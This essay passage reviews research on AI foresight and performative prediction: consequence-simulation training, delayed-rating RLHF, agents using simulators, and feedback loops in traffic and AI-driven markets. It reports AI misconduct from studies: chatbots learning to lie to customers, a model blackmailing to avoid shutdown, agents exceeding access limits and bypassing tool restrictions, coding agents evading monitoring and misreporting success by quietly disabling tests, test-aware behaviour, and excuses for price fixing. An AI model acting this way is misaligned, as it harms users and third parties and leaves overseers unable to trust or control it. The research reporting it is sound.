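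Another problem is that each likelihood label gives the chance of an event if everything before it in the chain has happened. If five successive events each have an 80 per cent chance, all five labels could reasonably be "high", although the chance of reaching the fifth is only about a third. A program that ranks events by these labels will give too much weight to disasters late in the chain. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model the uncertainty in a chain of events, and say that precise probabilities would be hard to get.

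They also catalogued the mistakes in the projected events. Of these, 71.6 per cent were causal, meaning that one event would not lead to the next, 16.2 per cent were logical, 5.4 per cent were about timing and 1.4 per cent were factual. These percentages would fit a total of 74 errors, 53 of them causal, but they do not show how often projections were wrong. Training on the revised answers could teach a model the false causal links along with the true ones.

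GPT-4o's verdicts could not show whether the projected consequences were accurate, because it judged the answers and nobody checked whether those consequences would happen. A revised answer often explains the consequences, which makes it sound careful even if they are wrong.

Sun and colleagues compared projections with history only once, using the case of Volkswagen, which fitted its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. They wrote a request from an engineer who wanted to build such software, leaving out names and dates. GPT-4o mini's projections included an official investigation and a public outcry, and the revised answer advised against the plan. But the scheme is so distinctive that a model could recognise it without the names, just as a model asked to forecast the autumn 2020 wave of COVID-19 could draw on accounts of that wave.

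The example is also too easy, because the engineer asks for help deceiving a regulator, and an adviser could refuse that without predicting anything. The projected events are mainly what would happen to the company if the deception were discovered. The cars would pollute the air even if it weren't, and an adviser with foresight would have to mention that effect on society.

### Rating the advice after the outcome

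Sun and colleagues' method gives the model more to consider before it answers. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the information available to the people or programs that rate the answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard form of post-training, raters compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. A rater who judges shopping advice right after the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess.

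Suppose a customer needs a television with a very sharp 8K screen and the shop has none. A chatbot that admits this gets three stars, while one that falsely claims a set has 8K gets five, because the customer rates it before the television arrives. After delivery the customer would have given it one star, so training on the early ratings teaches the chatbot to lie.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings made after the simulated results of their advice were known. A simulated customer talked to the chatbot and decided what to buy, a language model described how the purchase turned out, and an evaluator then chose between two conversations. A large Llama model played the customer and the evaluator and generated the outcomes, while smaller Llama models were the chatbots. The team collected 10,000 training comparisons each for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

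A score separate from the ratings measures the customer's real benefit. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $800 and the customer pays $1,000 for a different one, the score is 0.8.

In simulated shopping, training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied while their real benefit fell below zero. Training on delayed ratings increased both satisfaction and benefit. The team then had 200 people try chatbots trained each way. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service before and after buyers learned whether the item met their needs.

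| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The problem is hard to notice because, as the first row shows, people were about equally happy with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. The differences in the other rows are far too large to be due to chance. Unlike Sun and colleagues' comparisons, this study also measured whether people ended up better off.

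But the chatbots only had to make easy predictions. They could always see a table of every product's features, so the training taught them to report its contents honestly. The outcome was already in the shop's records, and one customer's purchase did not change the shop. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture complicated causes over a long period.

They also argue that the simulated outcomes need not be accurate. The simulator's mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. This is a good argument about honesty, but the advice could still be bad. A simulator that left out migration would show mayors only the benefits of new housing, and an honest chatbot trained on it would keep recommending homes without mentioning jobs.

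### Agents with a perfect simulator

A developer could avoid the inaccurate simulator, at least in a test, by giving an agent an exact one and letting it decide when to look ahead. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* with nine models that handle text and images. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way through rooms, move objects with a robot arm and push boxes to marked squares. The simulator was a copy of the task itself, so it showed exactly what would happen.

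The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Attempts in which it used the simulator | Success without a simulator | Success with one available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

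Most agents seldom used the simulator to look ahead. Llama 4 Maverick, which nearly always did, had the largest drop in performance. GPT-5 had the largest improvement, from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake task. On questions about pictures, where the simulator was a video model, GPT-5 never used it.

Qian and colleagues then told the agents to simulate every action before taking it. Average success fell on all four tasks, by more than it had when simulation was optional. Agents got stuck making new plans, misread what they had seen, or used the simulator to confirm their first idea instead of comparing several. The attempts with the most simulations were also the least successful, but this is weaker evidence because agents probably run more simulations when a task is hard.

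The simulator's design may explain part of the failure. In the published procedure, every simulation starts from the real current situation, so an agent cannot simulate one action and then a second that follows it. In the box puzzle, pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, but the picture right after the push looks harmless. The agents could therefore preview an action's immediate result but had to work out the delayed results themselves.

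OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-5, and they may use a simulator better. Still, the result suggests that attaching a good system dynamics model to an agent may not be enough to solve the foresight problem. Qian and colleagues recommend training agents to use simulators, with rewards for varied and informative queries and penalties for making too many.

### Would the training carry over?

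Developers cannot simulate every request a model will receive, so what it learns from simulated consequences has to carry over to new subjects. It also has to carry over from giving advice to taking action. The best evidence on this second kind of transfer comes from research on ethics rather than foresight.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in invented dilemmas, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar cases in which an AI behaved well, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1 per cent.

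The team got the same improvement from 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 85 million by using a different kind of conversation, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The quality of the advice was critical, as misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

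Training on cases like those in the test did not improve behaviour in separate, broader audits, but the model trained on advice did best in one of them. This is encouraging for Sun and colleagues' approach because it shows that learning to advise people can change how a model itself behaves. It also suggests that a model would learn more from an answer that explains how new homes attract migrants than from one that only recommends building fewer.

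But Claude could already explain why blackmail is wrong, so the training only had to get it to apply that principle. Predicting what will happen to a city also requires correct beliefs about cause and effect, and a model may generalize from a confident explanation of a false cause just as well as from an explanation of a true one. Kutasov and colleagues did not test predictions, so their experiment cannot show whether learning about housing would help a model foresee the collapse of a fishery.

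What a model learns from an example can also depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. Similarly, an answer warning a mayor about migration could teach one model to look for people's responses to a policy and another to be wary of housing.

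A developer who deleted every projection with an obvious causal error could still pass on the projecting model's habit of inventing causes to the model being trained. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that filtering undesirable answers out of training data often works surprisingly poorly. For two unwanted behaviours, the paper identifies small sets of requests where deleting the requests did not remove the behaviour, but having another model write the answers did.

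In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so good generalisation is possible. But the agents could check their progress against public tests for each fault, and a developer teaching social foresight has no comparable test whose answers come from real outcomes. Anthropic's interpretability team still includes generalisation in its basic research, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

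### Foreseeing harm and avoiding it

One failure reported by Sun and colleagues shows a different limit. A user planning to rob a shop asked how long he should make his driver wait. The program predicted reasonable reactions from the people a robbery would affect, and its revised answer urged him to reconsider, but then advised him to keep the wait as short as possible.

More foresight would not have fixed that answer. A researcher can test whether an AI did not foresee a harm, or foresaw it and did not avoid it, by supplying the missing information and running the same case again. If the AI then behaves differently, it lacked the information or had not thought of it. If it behaves the same way, the problem is how it weighs the harm against its task.

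Anthropic did something close to this in a September 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises, and their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Researchers went back to points in the records, changed the evidence the model saw and let it continue.

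Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It could describe the harm but discounted it. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered the company. It went ahead significantly less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack, so it had mainly failed to check whether it had permission.

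Each of the two failures can also make the other worse. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. If so, training it to imagine consequences might mostly give it more reasons to expect no harm.

Less serious cases follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts Claude's unintended actions into four groups. In one, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Poor foresight could explain this, if Claude did not consider that somebody would have to deal with the form. It is a worse explanation for the cases in which Claude got around a fee or an access token to reach data, or used link-shortening services to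 evade limits on its own tool, because Claude had already run into the restriction and did not need to predict anything to see that someone wanted to limit access. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders whether or not poor foresight caused the actions.

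Sometimes the agent's own reasoning settles the matter. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents. About 2 per cent contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and a similar share contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable a test, then disabled it without saying so. This kind of evidence is getting harder to collect because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example. Changing the evidence an agent is given and watching what it does will therefore be more reliable than reading its explanations.

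Foresight can help an AI do harm. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a business exercise, although it had earlier called price fixing unethical. An agent that understood how rivals and customers respond to prices would be better at fixing them. Training on simulated consequences would discourage this only if those consequences included the customers' losses, just as a city model has to include the people who leave.

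Tests for either failure need care because agents may behave differently in a test than at work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in tests than in similar real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose improved its behaviour substantially, and telling it a false one made its behaviour worse. A test that is obviously about long-term harm could therefore make an agent look more far-sighted than it would be when a mayor asks for a housing plan.

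## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

If an AI that gives a mayor a housing plan also advises builders, landlords and families thinking of moving, its predictions influence what all of them do, and therefore whether the predictions come true. Economists were debating this problem long before people could ask an AI for advice.

### Can a public forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any forecast they took seriously and so change the outcome. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani replied that a forecaster could allow for the reaction.

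Suppose a navigation service forecasts how many cars a minute will use a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high. A forecast of zero attracts drivers, so it is too low. A forecast high enough to keep every driver away is too high. If traffic changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, some forecast in between must be exactly right. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts in 1954.

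The argument shows that a correct forecast exists, not how to find it. But for a whole economy, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

In 1976 Robert Lucas raised a related objection to the models that governments used to choose policies. Suppose unemployment is 6 per cent when inflation is what people expect, and half a point lower for each point of inflation above that. In years when people expect 2 per cent inflation and get 4, unemployment is 5 per cent. A modeller with only the figures from those years might advise the government to keep inflation at 4 per cent. But people would come to expect 4 per cent, and unemployment would return to 6.

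The Lucas critique is that a relationship estimated under one policy can shift when the policy changes, because people change how they make decisions. Keynesian economists questioned whether this explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. The critique still applies to any model fitted to past behaviour, including an AI trained only on data from a period when a hospital's referrals were steady.

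### A road that drivers avoid

Let $f$ be the published forecast for the road and $y$ the number of cars a minute that actually come:

$$y = 60 + b\,f$$

Here $b$ is negative because drivers avoid predicted congestion. Each morning the service publishes the previous day's count as its forecast. The table starts from a forecast of 30.

| Day | Forecast when b = −0.5 | Forecast when b = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
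| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 45 | 24 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 31.2 |
| 4 | 41.3 | 22.6 |
| 5 | 39.4 | 32.9 |
| 6 | 40.3 | 20.5 |
| 7 | 39.8 | 35.4 |

A forecast is self-consistent if publishing it makes it come true. Setting $y$ equal to $f$ gives

$$f^*=\frac{60}{1-b}$$

which is 40 when $b$ is −0.5 and about 27 when $b$ is −1.2. The gap between the forecast and $f^*$ is multiplied by $b$ every day, so it halves in the middle column and grows by a fifth in the right-hand one, changing sign each time. A correct forecast exists in both cases, but in the second the service keeps moving away from it. The swings stop growing only when a forecast of 60 empties the road and the next day's forecast of zero fills it again.

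Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this reasoning to machine-learning models. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A developer who retrains such a model on recent data is in the position of the navigation service, because the previous version helped to produce the data. They proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

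$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far outcomes can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the error measure, so when it is high, error rises steeply as the model moves away from its best setting. $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the error measure can change when the parameters or the data change. In the road example, if the error is $\frac12(y-f)^2$, its slope is $f-y$, which changes by one unit when either $f$ or $y$ does. So $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, and the condition is that $b$ lies between −1 and 1.

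Retraining can also fail if people's response jumps at some forecast. Suppose all 60 drivers come when the forecast is below 30 and none come when it is 30 or more. No forecast is then correct, and the service's forecast alternates between zero and 60 as it retrains. Real responses can jump like this. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where officials use a cutoff in students' predicted chance of graduating to decide who gets help, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

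Farina and Perdomo proved that a forecaster can reach a kind of stability by mixing several forecasts, however people respond. The method must have low regret, meaning that over time it does almost as well as the best single forecast chosen in hindsight. On the road with the jump, its forecasts would hover around 30, while the road would carry 60 cars on some days and none on others. No fixed forecast would have done better on those days, but each day's forecast would be wrong by about 30 cars.

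The smooth road with $b$ at −1.2 is easier to fix. If the service moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest count, the forecasts run 30, 27 and 27.3, and the swings disappear. This is the patient bather's solution, but it fails when people's response strongly reinforces the forecast, as when predicting a 1 per cent fall in a share price causes enough selling to push it down by more than 1 per cent. The gradual-update formula in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) then moves the forecast away from its self-consistent value, however small the steps are.

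### When everyone follows the same advice

The value of $b$ depends on how many drivers use the forecast. Suppose that 60 drivers a minute would take the road if they had no forecast, and that a share $s$ of them follow the service. Each extra car in the forecast puts off 2 per cent of those followers. The number who stay away is then $60s \times 0.02f$, so

$$y = 60 - 1.2\,s\,f \qquad\text{and}\qquad b=-1.2\,s$$

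The forecasts settle if 42 per cent of drivers follow the service, when $b$ is about −0.5, but not if everyone follows it, when $b$ is −1.2. They stop settling at 83 per cent, although no individual driver has become more sensitive to the forecast. Dividing the drivers among five competing services would make no difference if all five published yesterday's count.

*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) uses a more realistic model of two routes, in which the share of drivers with an app again multiplies the response. Drivers in this model react immediately to current travel times, and traffic always settles, so a high share of app followers doesn't necessarily cause swings when the information has no delay. But when most drivers have the app and follow it closely, traffic can settle into a state where average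 travel times are longer and some cars can't get onto either route.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, put real recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom and other services into a traffic simulator for Florence, Milan and Rome. As more simulated drivers followed a service, they used fewer roads. In heavy traffic in Rome, carbon dioxide emissions were lowest when 20 per cent of drivers used Bing Maps. At much higher shares, emissions rose to as much as 9 per cent above the level with no users. In Milan, though, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent when everyone used them. The recommendations were based on typical traffic and did not respond to the simulated jams, so the study tests crowding but not day-to-day swings.

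### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A forecast can be self-consistent and still be poor. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that an algorithm can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however people respond to them, but that these forecasts may explain none of the differences between outcomes.

Suppose teachers and pupils adjust their efforts to a published forecast so completely that each pupil's chance of passing an exam equals the forecast. A forecaster who gives every pupil 50 per cent will be right on average but unable to say who will pass. One who gives every pupil 100 per cent will be right about all of them, and so will one who gives every pupil zero. An AI rewarded only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the forecast that makes everyone pass to the one that makes everyone fail. In *Performative Prediction*,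 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use the term "steering" for gaining accuracy by changing the outcomes instead of learning to predict them.

### Do AI agents act alike?

A traffic forecast can change traffic because many drivers act on the same information in the same way. Separate AI agents could have the same effect without communicating if they are similar enough.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, then measured how closely the remainders agreed. If each remainder has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between traders is $\rho$, the variance of the average over $N$ traders is

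$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Adding traders shrinks the first term but does not change the second. In the experiment, the variance was 0.021 with one model and could not fall below 0.010 with any number of models.

Pairs of more capable models agreed more, and coming from the same company had no significant effect. Buying models from several companies may therefore offer less protection than it seems. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they provide much less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

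Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one stock, mixing language models with traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as the proportion of models in the market grew. When every model read commentary each round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the price moved further from the true value as that proportion grew. Under these conditions, the average pricing error in a market made up entirely of language models was five to seven times that of random trading. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the wrong direction more often than not.

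The simulation shows how a shared error can overwhelm a market, but it is a harsh test. The models read commentary that included an instruction to trade on the lower value, while the random traders read nothing and so could not be misled. People who read the same commentary might have done as badly. Each market also contained only one kind of language model, so the simulation did not test whether agreement between different models, which grew with capability, would cause the same harm.

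*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve paper, seems to point the other way, but it measures something different. It repeated an experiment on herding, which is when investors ignore their private information and copy others. Four language models relied on their own information in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for finance professionals. But a thousand copies of a model that never look at one another's trades will still all sell if they read the same false report. Hansen and Lee also found a bias that would make copies act alike. When they used red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions.

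Language models can also fail to act alike. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studied a simulated fund in which investors have more reason to withdraw their money if others do. When the fund was neither clearly strong nor clearly weak, models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and only some withdrew. This resembles the differences between identical runs of the beer game. Simpler agents that learned by trial and error acted together, but they withdrew too often once the fund carried a risk of default, because they learned from a few bad losses not to stay. Giving each language model a slightly different private signal made their decisions more consistent.

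AI financial advisers may harm markets more by following similar trading rules than by holding similar opinions. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated AI advisers managing the savings of many clients, representing them with equations fitted partly to real data rather than with actual language models. At the current concentration of the chatbot market, the advisers' opinions varied only as much as those of two independent investors. Yet spreading clients over more AI companies made almost no difference to market-wide selling. The damage came from automatic rules that sold shares when prices fell or became more volatile, which pushed prices down and set off more selling. Varying the rules' settings, spreading trades over several days and limiting the advisers' share of trading together made the worst price falls that the advisers caused 63 per cent smaller.

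None of these findings about AI investors comes from a real market. Ross and colleagues, Anand and colleagues and Kohli all used simulations, and Hansen and Lee used a laboratory task that they say is not a model of a market. Regulators are still worried. Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, reports a deputy governor's concern that trading agents could react in unison. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports a similar warning from Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank. There is little real behaviour to measure, because most current uses of AI in finance, according to Lagarde, involve limited autonomy.

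### What the loop cannot supply

A forecaster who draws the loop knows to ask whether people's response counteracts or reinforces the forecast, how strong it is and how long it takes. Drawing the loop also brings the advice that other copies of the AI are giving into the model. An AI that sends one driver down a side street should allow for the thousand others it has just sent there, as a good beer game player allows for beer already on order.

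It also suggests treating trust as a stock. Perdomo and colleagues assumed that the same forecast always gets the same response, regardless of earlier forecasts, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that drops this assumption. If drivers lose trust after a run of bad forecasts, fewer of them follow the service and the swings die down. The forecasts then improve, trust returns and the swings could begin again. People's caution during the COVID-19 pandemic also changed with experience.

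But we can't get the value of $b$ from the loop, and we may not be able to get it from a successful forecaster's records either. Suppose the service has published a forecast of 40 cars a minute every day for a year, and about 40 a minute have come. Three quite different roads would produce those records. The table shows what would happen on each if a new housing estate added 10 cars a minute.

| The road | Cars when the forecast is 40 | After the estate opens |
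|---|---|---|
| y = 40 (drivers ignore the forecast) | 40 | Forecasts settle at 50 |
| y = 60 − 0.5f | 40 | Forecasts settle at about 47 |
| y = 88 − 1.2f | 40 | Forecasts swing ever more widely around 45 |

To tell the roads apart, the service has to vary what drivers see. It could choose at random each day whether to publish 38 or 42. Average traffic on the two kinds of day would differ by 2 cars a minute if $b$ is −0.5, and by 4.8 if it is −1.2. If random daily variation has a standard deviation of 5 cars a minute, the service would need about 26 days of each forecast to distinguish these two values with reasonable confidence. But publishing figures it knows to be wrong would deceive drivers, so it would be better to show an honest forecast to a randomly varied share of them. The service would also have to repeat the experiment as more drivers joined, because $b$ would keep changing.
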